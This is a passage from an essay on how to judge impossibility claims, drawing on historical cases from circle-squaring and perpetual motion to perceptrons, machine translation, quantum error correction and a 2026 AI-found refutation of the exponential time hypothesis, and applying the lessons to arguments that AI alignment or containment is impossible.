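People have also begun to use Lean for theorems about AI. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) contains a Lean proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which says that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions acts as if maximizing the average value of some quantity. The paper offers the theorem as a foundation for alignment and defines an AI's preferences as aligned if, among other things, they respect clear human preferences and avoid catastrophic outcomes. Lean can check what follows from this definition, but not which human preferences are clear or which outcomes an actual system will avoid.

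*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026), which proves theorems about limits on what AI agents may do, states explicitly that Lean checks only whether the conclusions follow from the definitions and assumptions. Applying the conclusions to a real system takes further assumptions that Lean cannot test, for example that the software enforcing the limits intercepts every relevant action.

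The arguments that AI containment and alignment are undecidable rely mostly on Turing's halting theorem and Rice's theorem, and Mathlib has long contained checked proofs of both. But a proof assistant can't settle whether those theorems apply to the AI systems people build.

The formula shows how much a check would change the listener's estimate. A mathematical proof about AI is sound, in Ord and colleagues' sense, only if its steps are right and its premises fit the world. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the steps of a proof have a 90% chance of being right and the premises a 50% chance of fitting. The proof is then 45% likely to be sound, and a listener who would otherwise give alignment a 40% chance should give it 22%. Having Lean confirm every step would lower that only to 20%, while showing beyond doubt that the premises fit would lower it to 4%.

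Landry's informal argument is not yet ready to be checked in Lean, but trying to formalize it could be worthwhile even if the attempt failed. Axiom's agents found missing conditions in articles that specialists had relied on for decades, because they could not continue in Lean without those conditions. Formalizing the argument would require Landry and Ellen to state exactly what they assume about how well a control system can work, which is the step their critics most doubt.

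## What the record of past impossibility claims shows

Someone who can't check a proof or its premises can still ask how often experts have been right when they called something impossible. The science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke gave a well-known answer in *Profiles of the Future* (1962). According to his first law, a distinguished but elderly scientist who says something is possible is almost certainly right, and one who says something is impossible is very probably wrong.

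Clarke's law is hard to apply because sound and unsound claims of impossibility can look alike for a long time. An 1848 editorial in Scientific American, which JF Ptak Science Books has reproduced, called flying machines and perpetual motion "very old and unfortunate acquaintances". Both had a long record of failure at the time. A flying machine worked fifty-five years later, but no perpetual motion machine ever has.

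### The Academy and the circle-squarers

On 3 May 1775 the Paris Academy of Sciences voted to stop examining attempts to square the circle. It had just received one from La Frainaye, a valet of the Duke of Orléans, who claimed that π is exactly 256/81, or about 3.16. He had defined the square root of a number as one eighth of it, which is true of no positive number except 64. The Academy had received more than 300 papers on the subject since 1686, according to *Interdire la quadrature du cercle à l'Académie* (Jacob, 2005). Its published announcement also covered doubling the cube, trisecting the angle and perpetual motion machines.

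The Academy knew it had no proof that any of these was impossible. In 1701 its own journal had carried the remark that geometers would long ago have agreed that nobody could square the circle if they were willing to judge without absolute demonstrations. The only new theoretical result since then was Johann Heinrich Lambert's proof, published in 1768, that π is irrational. Few people noticed it, and it would not have settled the question, since √2 is also irrational and anyone can construct it as the diagonal of a unit square.

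The Academy gave four reasons for its decision. James Gregory and Isaac Newton had argued that no general formula gives the area of every sector of a circle from its chord, which suggested that the whole circle was no easier. The Academy had learned over seventy years that criticism never persuaded the authors. Many people believed that governments had promised a large reward for a solution. Finally, the obsession with the problem had ruined families.

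Jacob thinks the last reason was exaggerated, because only about ten of the roughly 150 authors she identified behaved unreasonably. One was Jacques Mathulon, a doctor in Lyon, who promised before a notary to pay a large sum to anyone who could refute him. The academician François Nicole did so in 1727, and a court had to make Mathulon pay. The rumour of a reward did circulate, but only about a tenth of the authors asked for money. Some had confused the problem with that of finding longitude at sea, which did carry a prize.

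Only the argument from Gregory and Newton bears on whether the circle can be squared, and it isn't conclusive. A particular case may be solvable even when no general method exists. For example, ruler and compass can trisect a right angle but not every angle. The other three reasons concern whether reading the papers was a good use of time. The Academy only needed to think a correct solution very unlikely to decide that it wasn't.

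The Paris Academy of Sciences was right in 1775 to stop examining proposed solutions for squaring the circle, trisecting the angle and doubling the cube. Wantzel and Lindemann proved in the next century that all three are impossible with ruler and compass. The long record of failure was better evidence of impossibility for these problems than for the Riemann hypothesis, because a proof of that hypothesis may use new mathematics, while circle-squarers were limited to the tools people had already tried for two thousand years.

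### A wheel that kept turning

The Academy also rejected perpetual motion before physicists had a general law against it, arguing that a force can produce only an effect equal to its cause. Scientists did not announce the conservation of energy until the 1840s, as Katzir (2019) notes in *Employment Before Formulation*, but they had been reasoning from more limited versions of the idea for much longer.

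In the late sixteenth century the Flemish engineer Simon Stevin used the impossibility of perpetual motion to work out the forces on a slope. He imagined a loop of evenly spaced balls draped over a wedge with one side twice as long as the other, so that twice as many balls lay on the long side. If they pulled harder than the balls on the short side, the loop would slide round forever, because another ball would replace each one that moved on. Stevin assumed this couldn't happen, so he concluded that the two sides balance and that each ball on the long side pulls half as hard as one on the short side. Anyone can confirm this result with weights.

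In the 1710s, Johann Bessler, who called himself Orffyreus, exhibited large covered wheels in Germany that seemed to refute the assumption that perpetual motion is impossible. He said that shifting weights inside kept them turning forever. The ruler of Hesse-Kassel had one locked in a sealed room for several weeks, and it was still turning rapidly when the room was opened. Jenkins (2013), in *The mechanical career of Councillor Orffyreus, confidence man*, lists Gottfried Leibniz, Johann Bernoulli and the Leiden professor Willem 's Gravesande among the people who took the wheel seriously.

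's Gravesande even argued that such a wheel was possible. He believed at first that a moving body's capacity to do work was proportional to its speed, and a body that falls 4 feet reaches twice the speed of one that falls 1 foot. A weight that drops 1 foot four times in succession would then yield 4 units of work, but raising it 4 feet again would take only 2, leaving 2 to drive a mill. To test this, he dropped masses onto soft clay or wax and measured the dents. The results convinced him that the capacity grows with the square of the speed, which means that raising the weight takes all 4 units. He withdrew his argument in 1722.

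John Desaguliers, who ran experiments for the Royal Society, had already published a more general objection in 1721. A wheel driven only by gravity must keep lowering its centre of mass to keep turning. But after each full turn every weight is back at its original height, so it has lost on the way up whatever speed it gained on the way down. The objection applies to every arrangement of weights, including any Orffyreus might have been hiding.

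Orffyreus's maid ran away in 1727 and revealed that she, his wife, his brother and Orffyreus himself had turned the wheels from an adjacent room. 's Gravesande refused to believe her. By then he accepted that gravity alone could not drive a wheel, but he thought Orffyreus had found some new force of nature. Desaguliers's argument was about gravity, so it could not rule out such a force, which required a law that covers every source of power.

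Evidence for such a law came from many fields. Katzir shows that from the 1810s onwards, Augustin Fresnel, André-Marie Ampère, Michael Faraday and others assumed that power cannot come from nothing, or that some quantity like it is conserved, and used this to derive new results about light, electromagnetism, batteries, heat engines and the warmth of animals. Each success was a separate test of the assumption. Even so, the impossibility of perpetual motion was an unproved axiom of thermodynamics, as Museo Galileo's *The end of perpetual motion?* points out. The museum adds that physicists now consider perpetual motion extremely improbable rather than strictly impossible. This qualification applies to machines that would run on the random heat of their surroundings, but not to machines that would create energy, which would violate the conservation law itself.

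### Newcomb's flying machine

Simon Newcomb, one of the most eminent American astronomers of his day, argued in *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901) that a machine able to carry a person through the air would require "some new metal or some new force". He based this mainly on how weight and wing area change with size. Doubling every dimension of a machine makes its volume, and so its weight, eight times as great, but its wing area only four times as great, so each square foot of wing has to hold up twice the weight. By his reckoning, the engine's power also grows by less than a factor of eight, so it doesn't keep up with the weight either.

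Newcomb concluded that small machines have the advantage, and that a watchmaker would build the first successful one, which would carry nothing heavier than an insect. Flying animals seemed to support this, since most are insects, and the condor, which he put at the top of the size range, was said to have trouble flying after a large meal. He repeated the argument in The Independent in October 1903, and a newspaper summary, *The Prospects for Flying*, described it as resting on a law of nature "which we are bound to accept". Eight weeks later, on 17 December, Orville Wright telegraphed his father about four successful flights. *The Achievement of Flight* reproduces the telegram, which gives an average speed through the air of 31 miles an hour.

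The law about weight and area is correct, but it doesn't imply what Newcomb thought, because a wing's lift depends on the square of its speed as well as on its area. A machine doubled in every dimension has eight times the weight and four times the wing area, so it needs twice the lift from each square foot, which it gets by flying about 1.4 (√2) times as fast. A Boeing 747 at full load puts about 100 times as much weight on each square foot of wing as the Wrights' machine did. Before Newcomb wrote, Scientific American's *Is a Flying Machine a Mechanical Possibility?* had already reported a French study which found that heavier flying animals have less wing for their weight.

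Flying faster takes more power, so for a given engine and design there is a largest machine that can fly. Newcomb never calculated that limit. He needed to show that it was below the weight of a man, but he offered only a general impression of the materials available. He wanted a metal so stiff that a sheet 20 metres square and a millimetre thick would not bend, yet would weigh no more than a ton. Aluminium nearly meets the weight requirement, at about 1.1 tonnes, but is far too floppy. The Wrights got their stiffness from the structure instead, by bracing two cloth-covered wings against each other with wooden struts and wire. They drove the machine with a 12-horsepower petrol engine and needed no new metal or new force.

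Newcomb was more careful than his reputation suggests. He declined to give a yes or no answer on whether invention alone could produce an airship. His main point was that "We have seen many wonders, therefore nothing is impossible" is a bad argument, and he cited the three Greek problems as examples of long searches that ended in proofs of impossibility. His point is sound, but his own calculation covered only copies of one design at different sizes, while those proofs cover every possible ruler-and-compass construction.

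### Networks with one layer and many

In the 1960s many researchers hoped that perceptrons, simple machines loosely inspired by the brain, would learn to recognize almost anything. In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) set out to establish what they could do. A perceptron runs a set of simple tests on its input, multiplies each result by a weight and adds up the products. It outputs yes if the total exceeds a threshold. It learns by adjusting the weights.

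The best-known limitation concerns exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Suppose a single unit receives inputs x and y, each 0 or 1, and answers yes when w₁x + w₂y is greater than θ. To get all four cases right, it must satisfy four conditions:

- For inputs 0 and 0 the answer is no, so 0 ≤ θ.
- For inputs 1 and 0 the answer is yes, so w₁ > θ.
- For inputs 0 and 1 the answer is yes, so w₂ > θ.
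- For inputs 1 and 1 the answer is no, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ.

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ, which contradicts the fourth. No choice of weights satisfies all four conditions, so training cannot find one.

The same conflict makes much larger perceptrons fail. Minsky and Papert proved that if each test covers only a small region of a picture, no perceptron can tell whether all the parts of a figure are connected. One example is a figure with three long horizontal lines and, at each end, a short stroke that joins the middle line to either the top line or the bottom one. If both strokes go up, the bottom line is loose. Moving only the left stroke down connects the whole figure, so to classify it correctly, the perceptron's total must rise above the threshold. The same is true of moving only the right stroke down.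 No test covers both ends, so moving both strokes down adds the two increases together and raises the total even further. The perceptron therefore classifies the figure as connected, although the top line is now loose.

These theorems are as true today as they were in 1969, but adding a second layer removes the difficulty with exclusive-or. In the first layer, one unit outputs 1 if x + y is greater than 0.5, and another outputs 1 if x + y is greater than 1.5. A third unit subtracts the second output from the first and outputs 1 if the result is greater than 0.5, which happens only when exactly one input is 1.

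Minsky and Papert knew that networks with more layers can compute more, but they doubted that anyone could train them well. In a passage that Quotewise quotes, they saw no reason to expect the virtues of the simple perceptron, including its theorem that learning eventually succeeds, to carry over to the version with many layers. They called this "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile" and invited others to confirm or reject it. Their experience supported the judgment, because they had seen perceptrons do well on easy problems and fail quickly on harder ones, and making the machines bigger had not usually helped much.

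Researchers rejected Minsky and Papert's judgment. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized backpropagation, which calculates how much each weight in a network with many layers contributes to its error, and so how to adjust that weight. The language models behind today's chatbots are networks of this kind, and they have improved greatly with size. Minsky and Papert thought a powerful convergence theorem might be needed. No one found one of comparable generality, but training worked without it. O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls their remark the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology.

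People who reach that verdict blame Minsky and Papert for a guess the two had labelled as a guess. *Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, an online chapter about the book, holds that the theorems were correct but that other AI researchers interpreted them in a way that led the field to nearly abandon neural networks for over a decade. Papert later told the story as a fairy tale in which he and Minsky are huntsmen sent to kill Snow White, republished in The Daily Papert's *One AI or Many?*. Minsky complained in an interview that people believed a "false rumor" that later methods had escaped the limits. He was right that the theorems still held, but people had stopped building the kind of machine they applied to.

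### The box in the pen

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel was one of the first people to work full-time on machine translation, at MIT in the early 1950s. By 1960 he had concluded that the field's main goal, fully automatic translation comparable to the work of a good human translator, was not feasible. He offered what he called a demonstration of this in an appendix to *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*.

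Bar-Hillel asked readers to imagine a short story in which Little John looks for his toy box and finally finds it. The story continues, "The box was in the pen." An English speaker knows at once that "pen" means a playpen, because a toy box is too big to fit inside a writing pen. Many languages use unrelated words for the two, so a translator has to choose. Bar-Hillel argued that neither grammar nor a dictionary can settle the choice, and that nearby words don't reliably settle it either, so the translator has to know how big the objects are.

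He then considered giving the machine an encyclopedia as well as a dictionary, but dismissed this as "utterly chimerical", arguing that the number of facts people know is in some sense infinite. He concluded that no existing or imaginable program could choose the right meaning.

The first half of this argument has held up well. Translation does require knowledge of the world, and the rule-based systems of the time failed because they lacked it. In the second half, Bar-Hillel assumed that people would give a machine this knowledge by writing down facts one by one and adding rules for reasoning from them. Language models instead learn from enormous amounts of text, by adjusting their weights to predict what comes next, so nobody has to enter the fact that a box doesn't fit in a biro. The appeal to infinity was suspect even in 1960, since a human translator stores whatever he knows in a finite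 brain.

Current language models easily handle the example on which Bar-Hillel rested his case. Asked for a German version of his story, they put the box in a *Laufstall* (a playpen), not a *Stift* (a writing pen). As of 2026, anyone with a phone can get a fluent translation of ordinary text between major languages, with no human involved. Quality still varies. Kocmi and colleagues, who run an annual comparison of translation systems, subtitled their 2024 findings *The LLM Era Is Here but MT Is Not Solved Yet*. Languages with little written text remain harder to translate, and publishers and courts still want a person to check the result. If "high quality" means never needing such a check, Bar-Hillel's goal has not been met, but human translators don't meet that standard either.

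### Noise in quantum computers

In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could factor large numbers quickly, but physicists soon argued that nobody would be able to build one big enough. A quantum computer works with qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1 that almost any contact with the surroundings disturbs. If each operation has a one in a thousand chance of going wrong, a calculation with a million operations will almost certainly contain an error. In 1995 William Unruh found that disturbance from the surroundings severely limits how long a calculation can be. Rolf Landauer of IBM raised similar doubts.

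Ordinary computers handle errors by keeping extra copies of data and comparing them. This seemed impossible for quantum computers, because no process can copy an unknown quantum state (a theorem from 1982), and measuring a qubit to check whether it has changed destroys its superposition of 0 and 1. The errors can also be of any size, since a qubit can drift slightly towards another state without flipping.

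Shor and Andrew Steane found ways around these obstacles in 1995 and 1996. The simplest case is correcting flips between 0 and 1. The computer takes a qubit in the state α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, where α and β give the proportions of the combination, and spreads it over three qubits as α|000⟩ + β|111⟩. The theorem about copying doesn't forbid this, because no single qubit is in the original state. The computer then checks only whether the first two qubits agree and whether the last two agree. If only the first pair disagrees, the first qubit has flipped. If both pairs disagree, the middle one has. The checks don't reveal α or β, so the combination survives. If a qubit has drifted only part of the way, the check forces it into either no flip or a complete one, which the computer can undo. Shor's full code uses nine qubits and also corrects the other basic kind of quantum error, which changes the sign between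 the two parts of the combination.

The checks are quantum operations too, and can introduce new errors. In the late 1990s, several groups addressed this problem with the threshold theorem. Suppose an encoded operation fails only if at least two of its parts fail, and that 10,000 pairs of parts could cause such a failure. If each part fails independently with probability p, the encoded operation fails with probability at most 10,000p². When p is one in 100,000, this limit is one in a million. A second level of encoding lowers it to one in 100 million, and a third to one in a trillion. But if p is one in 1,000, encoding can raise the failure rate to one in 100, and further levels can make it worse. The threshold in this example is one in 10,000. Below it, a calculation can be as long as we like, given enough qubits.

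This turned a claim of impossibility into an engineering question, and some experts still expected the answer to be no. In *Quantum Computing: Dream or Nightmare?* (1996), Serge Haroche and Jean-Michel Raimond, who knew about the new codes, predicted that using them would become exceedingly difficult beyond a few operations. Haroche later shared a Nobel Prize for experiments on single quantum systems, so he knew the practical difficulties well.

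In December 2024, Google researchers reported an experiment with error rates below the threshold in *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold*. They stored one encoded qubit in square grids of three sizes. Each increase in size cut the error rate by a factor of about 2.14, and the largest, which used 101 qubits, had an error rate of 0.143% per round of correction. At that rate of improvement, reaching one error in a million rounds would take 1,457 physical qubits per encoded qubit. In 2025, a Harvard-led group using up to 448 atoms held by lasers also found that errors fell as the code grew.

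Gil Kalai, a mathematician at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, has disputed since the 2000s that quantum error correction can succeed on a large scale. He accepts the threshold theorem but doubts that its premises fit real devices. He conjectured early on that errors in closely linked qubits tend to occur together, which would undermine the calculation with pairs. He later argued that small noisy quantum devices are computationally too weak to produce the high-quality codes that error correction depends on. When Google announced its 2024 result, Kalai advised caution and suggested that flaws in the company's methods might account for some of its claims.

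The experiments are strong evidence against Kalai's prediction about codes, especially since two groups with very different hardware have seen the same pattern. The results don't yet refute his prediction about large computations, because storing one encoded qubit is much easier than calculating with thousands. In tests with a simpler code, Google's researchers also found bursts of related errors about once an hour, which would ruin a calculation lasting days unless engineers can eliminate them. Kalai's position is at least precise enough for experiments to settle.

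### Testing Clarke's law

Newcomb, one of Clarke's own examples, was 66 when his 1901 article appeared, and he fits the law. But the law fails for Leibniz and Jean d'Alembert. Leibniz, one of the greatest scientists in Europe, was 70 when he recommended Orffyreus's wheel to the Russian tsar's physician as a valuable invention, so under the law he was almost certainly right. D'Alembert, who led the academicians in favour of refusing circle-squarers, was 57 at the time of the vote, so under the law he was very probably wrong. Clarke was joking about age, since he suggested that in physics "elderly" means over thirty.

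Testing how often experts are right when they call something impossible would require a list of all such claims and their outcomes, and no such list seems to exist. The well-known lists collect failures, such as a professor ruling out aeroplanes weeks before one flew, because failures make good stories. Correct claims, such as engineers' dismissals of perpetual motion machines, are rarely retold.

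It isn't even clear how such a census should count claims. The Academy's refusal in 1775 could count as one correct claim, or it could stand for more than 300 wrong papers. Counted the second way, the circle-squarers alone would outnumber the entries on most lists of embarrassing predictions. Wrong claims are also overrepresented among those with a known outcome, because one flight was enough to refute Newcomb, while a true claim may stay unconfirmed for centuries unless someone finds a proof.

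People who draw on such lists usually have a conclusion in mind. *Historical Perspective*, a page on a website about Orffyreus's wheel, retells Newcomb's failure to suggest that physicists may also be wrong about perpetual motion. The page could have named many failed wheels, which are much closer to the case in question. Isaac Asimov addressed this situation in a corollary to Clarke's law, proposed in 1977, which holds that if the public rallies with great fervour around an idea that elderly scientists reject, the scientists are probably right.

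The closest thing to a systematic study in AI is *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), by Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. They examined five predictions, including the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth conference and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 attack on AI research. The Dartmouth organizers, who were leading experts, expected significant progress from one summer's work and were far too optimistic. Dreyfus, an outsider, correctly predicted that the methods of the 1960s would run into serious trouble, although his broader doubts about what digital computers could do have held up poorly. Clarke's law does poorly on these two cases. Armstrong and his colleagues found that experts were generally overconfident and that their dates for future AI were unreliable. But they chose the five predictions because they were famous, so the study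 doesn't show how often pessimists are right.

### What separated the right claims from the wrong ones

The cases are more useful for comparing arguments than for calculating how often impossibility claims hold. In the claims that held, someone could describe every permitted method precisely enough to reason about all of them at once. Ruler and compass allow only two kinds of step. Desaguliers could ignore the details of a wheel because any arrangement of weights returns to its starting height. Bar-Hillel had no such description of "imaginable" programs, so he could examine only those he had thought of himself. Newcomb named his materials but could not survey the machines that people might build from them.

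An impossibility claim is also more credible when several arguments support it and don't share a premise. The ban on perpetual motion led to correct results about slopes, light, batteries and heat engines, and a mistake in one of these fields would not have undermined the results in the others. The early pessimists about quantum computing also agreed with each other, but their estimates all assumed that errors would accumulate uncorrected, so the discovery of quantum error correction weakened all of them.

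When a claim combined a proof with an opinion, the opinion failed. Minsky and Papert proved theorems about one kind of network and guessed about another. Von Neumann's theorem about averages was valid, but physicists wrongly applied it to theories like Bohm's. The law of areas and volumes that Newcomb used is still in engineering textbooks. In each case, the proven part lent authority to a conclusion it didn't support, and readers who checked only the mathematics would have found no error.

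Six cases, all with outcomes known in advance, are a small basis for these rules, and a different selection might suggest others. Still, a reader can use the rules to question claims about AI. The theorems that no procedure can judge every program are as precise as the work on perceptrons, but applying them to the systems that companies will build is, so far, the kind of extension that Minsky and Papert got wrong. Landry's argument is closer to Bar-Hillel's. He rules out every control system that anyone could design, but he doesn't describe those systems exactly enough to show what they all have in common.

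## Problems called hard because of an unproved assumption

Computer scientists call many problems hard although nobody has proved that they are. They have proved only conditional results, which show that a problem is hard if some hypothesis is true. Such a proof can be correct even if the hypothesis is false. In October 2026, a hypothesis behind hundreds of these results turned out to be false.

Researchers have little choice but to use assumptions. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions*, a 2016 post on the blog Computational Complexity, that the field lacks the tools to prove strong limits outright.

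### The hypothesis and its strong form

The exponential time hypothesis concerns 3SAT, the problem of setting true-or-false variables to satisfy a list of conditions that each offer up to three alternatives. With n variables, exhaustive search tries up to 2ⁿ assignments. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) reports that an algorithm published in 1985 needs only about 1.618ⁿ steps. Later algorithms lowered the base to about 1.307, but the improvements since 2005 have been in the fourth decimal place or beyond. For 100 variables, lowering the base from 2 to 1.307 reduces the number of steps from about 10³⁰ to about 4 × 10¹¹.

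In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that the base can't get arbitrarily close to 1. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) holds that there is a constant c > 0 such that no algorithm solves 3SAT in 2ᶜⁿ steps. People often shorten this to "3SAT has no 2^o(n) algorithm", where o(n) stands for any function that becomes a vanishing fraction of n as n grows. Such an algorithm is called subexponential. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) points out a slight difference between the two versions: refuting the original takes only a separate algorithm for each c, not a single algorithm that beats every 2ᶜⁿ bound.

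The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) concerns kSAT, in which a condition may have up to k alternatives. The hypothesis is that for every ε > 0 there is some k for which kSAT can't be solved in 2^((1−ε)n) steps. If SETH is true, exhaustive search becomes almost unbeatable as the conditions get longer. SETH implies ETH, so refuting ETH would also refute SETH.

### A hardness proof for another problem

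Independent Set is the problem of deciding whether a network contains t points with no two joined by a line. To show that it is hard if ETH holds, we translate 3SAT into it.

A list of m conditions with three alternatives each can be turned into a network. Each condition becomes a triangle, with each corner labelled with one of its alternatives. Additional lines join every corner labelled "a is true" to every corner labelled "a is false", and likewise for the other variables. The question is then whether the network has m points, no two of which are joined.

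Any such set contains exactly one corner of each triangle, because the corners of a triangle are joined to each other. The lines between triangles keep the chosen labels from contradicting each other, so we can set the variables as the labels require, and every condition holds. Conversely, if some choice of values satisfies the list, at least one alternative in each condition is true, and picking one true corner from each triangle gives m points with no two joined. The two questions therefore always have the same answer.

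The network has 3m points, so an algorithm that solved Independent Set on N points in 2^(0.01N) steps would solve 3SAT in about 2^(0.03m). But ETH concerns the number of variables, n, and m can be much larger than n. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Francis Zane handled this difference with a lemma that splits any list into a manageable number of lists, each with at most a constant multiple of n conditions. So if ETH holds, Independent Set has no subexponential algorithm.

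The more a translation enlarges a problem, the weaker the result. One example is the problem of finding a round trip that visits every point once in a network drawn without crossing lines. The standard translation to this problem squares the size, so the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) rules out only algorithms that take 2^o(√N) steps, where N is the size of the network.

SETH also implies limits for problems that computers already solve fairly fast. One such problem is to find, among n lists of 0s and 1s, two that never have a 1 in the same position. Comparing every pair takes about n² steps, and if SETH holds, no algorithm can solve the problem in about n^1.99 steps once the lists are long enough.

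### What experts believed

Gasarch has polled researchers on P versus NP three times. The share who thought P ≠ NP rose from 61% in 2002 to 83% in 2012 and 88% in 2019. There seems to be no comparable poll on ETH, but Ryan Williams, a leading expert on satisfiability algorithms, published his own estimates in *Some Estimated Likelihoods for Computational Complexity* (2019). He put the likelihood of P ≠ NP at 80%, ETH at 70% and SETH at 25%.

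Others were more comfortable with the hypotheses. Fortnow wrote in 2016 that nobody could be completely confident in assumptions like SETH, but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them soon. Beame (2024), in *ETH, SETH and Fine-Grained Complexity, Lifting*, told students that after more than fifty years of algorithms that barely improved on brute force, it seemed reasonable to conjecture that the true difficulty was close to that of brute force.

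That is an argument from failed attempts, and the same kind of argument had already misled people in this field. According to *An Invitation to "Fine-grained Complexity of NP-Complete Problems"* (2026), researchers once believed that brute force was unbeatable for several classic problems, but later work undermined or disproved this belief. The failures were also less independent than they looked. People had tried to find subexponential algorithms for both Independent Set and 3SAT, but an algorithm for either would have yielded one for the other.

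The Soviet mathematician Sergey Yablonsky mistakenly believed he had proved that brute force is unavoidable. In 2025 a journal published an article claiming that satisfiability requires close to exhaustive search. Allender and Williams (2025) replied in *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"* that the article made an unwarranted assumption about all possible algorithms.

### The refutation

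On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted ETH. The model's algorithm solves kSAT, for any fixed k, in a number of steps whose exponent is at most a constant times n·log log n/√(log n). The ratio of this exponent to n shrinks towards zero, though extremely slowly.

Anthropic released its own refutation shortly afterwards. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input. The references in *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #SAT* (2026) date OpenAI's preprint to 17 October.

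Both companies had their proofs checked in Lean. OpenAI also asked Williams to lead an outside review before publication, as 许 (2026) reports in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*. He recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis. None of them was paid or signed a confidentiality agreement. Impagliazzo called the first version completely unreadable, so the team prepared a clearer one for release. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, confirmed that the statement checked in Lean is the intended one, with a slightly weaker bound that is still subexponential.

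Simpler proofs followed almost at once. Shiva Kintali posted one on the day of the announcement, and Ryan O'Donnell had posted another by 28 October. Kintali gave a separate algorithm for each ε that takes about 2^(εn) steps. This is enough to refute the original form of ETH. According to Cook (2026), Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an 18-page proof in November, *An elementary refutation of ETH*, which they describe as elementary and self-contained. They had used ChatGPT extensively, but the main ideas were their own.

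### Adding and subtracting instead of searching

Both companies' algorithms count all the satisfying choices, which sounds harder than finding one. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) explains how Anthropic's version turns the counting into one enormous sum.

In a simplified picture, the conditions fall into K groups, and each variable appears in exactly two groups. Each group has a table with a 1 for every setting of its variables that satisfies all its conditions and a 0 for every other setting. Any choice of values for all the variables corresponds to one entry in each table. The product of these K entries is 1 if the choice satisfies every condition and 0 if it doesn't, so adding up the products over all 2ⁿ choices gives the number of solutions.

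The algorithm avoids going through all 2ⁿ products by rewriting the sum as a combination of other sums, some added and some subtracted, that each take less computation. For example, suppose we have 1,000 numbers x₁, x₂, … and 1,000 numbers y₁, y₂, …, and want the sum of all products xᵢyⱼ in which i and j differ. Computing each product separately takes 999,000 multiplications. If we instead multiply the total of the x's by the total of the y's and subtract the 1,000 products in which i and j are equal, we need only 1,001.

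The algorithm then merges groups and repeats the procedure on the result. Each repetition squares the number of groups and divides the exponent by about √2. With enough repetitions, the exponent falls below any fixed fraction of n, as refuting ETH requires.

The same arithmetic is why nobody will use the algorithm. Cutting the exponent by a factor of about 1,000 takes 20 levels, and even 2, squared 20 times, becomes 2^1,048,576. Szeider calculated that the better of OpenAI's two versions is plain exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses. For comparison, the observable universe contains about 2^266 atoms. Majdoddin improved Anthropic's algorithm considerably, but estimates that it would still not beat existing methods on general 3SAT with fewer than 2^(8.6 billion) variables. He also proved that, in a simplified model of the computation required, no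 algorithm organized in the same way can beat them below about 2^6,000 variables.

### What happened to the theorems

Every theorem of the form "if ETH holds, then this problem is hard" is still true, and the translation from 3SAT to Independent Set is still correct. But when a theorem's condition is false, the theorem doesn't establish whether its conclusion is true. As Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the failure of ETH and SETH doesn't make their consequences false. Each problem now has to be examined separately, and so far the results differ.

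The old conclusion is false for Independent Set. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) explains that the problem also translates back into 3SAT efficiently enough that a subexponential algorithm for 3SAT would give one for Independent Set.

Cluster Editing is the problem of deciding whether adding or removing at most k lines in total can turn a network into separate clusters in which every point is joined to every other. Researchers once conjectured that it has an algorithm that is subexponential in k, but others showed that the conjecture is false if ETH holds. The fast algorithm for 3SAT disproved ETH and so reopened the question, but didn't settle it directly. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) then showed how to transfer the speed-up to Cluster Editing, which proved the conjecture.

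For many other problems, nothing has improved. If the chosen points must form one connected piece, the natural translation into satisfiability uses about n·log n variables. The new algorithm saves a factor of only about √(log n) in the exponent, so the extra variables more than cancel the gain. The best algorithms for the travelling salesman problem still take roughly 2ⁿ steps.

Most of the old limits may survive in a weaker form. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues propose returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026). Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt put forward this hypothesis in 1990. It holds that no algorithm solves satisfiability on inputs of length L in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps, for any ε > 0. The new algorithms don't contradict this, because their exponent eventually exceeds n^c for every c < 1. If the hypothesis is true, Independent Set can't be solved in 2^(N^0.99)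 steps, and the round-trip problem on networks without crossing lines can't be solved in 2^(N^0.49) steps.

This hypothesis is weaker than ETH and therefore safer, but the evidence for it is still only that nobody has found a better algorithm. Brunner and colleagues seem aware of this, since they include a "line of succession" of still weaker assumptions to use if this one fails, and even discuss what to study if P = NP.

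### P versus NP after ETH

3SAT is NP-complete, which means it belongs to NP and every problem in NP translates into it with at most a polynomial increase in size. A 3SAT algorithm whose running time is bounded by a fixed power of n would therefore prove that P = NP. The new algorithm doesn't prove this, because its running time grows faster than every fixed power of n.

It doesn't even give subexponential algorithms for all of NP, because translating a problem into 3SAT may turn n variables into n⁵. An exponent of n^0.99 would then become n^4.95, which is worse than exhaustive search on the original problem. Fortnow notes that covering all of NP would require an exponent for 3SAT that grows more slowly than any power of n, and the new algorithms are far from that. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he says he has given up predicting what AI will prove next,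 but still believes that P versus NP needs techniques that AI won't find on its own.

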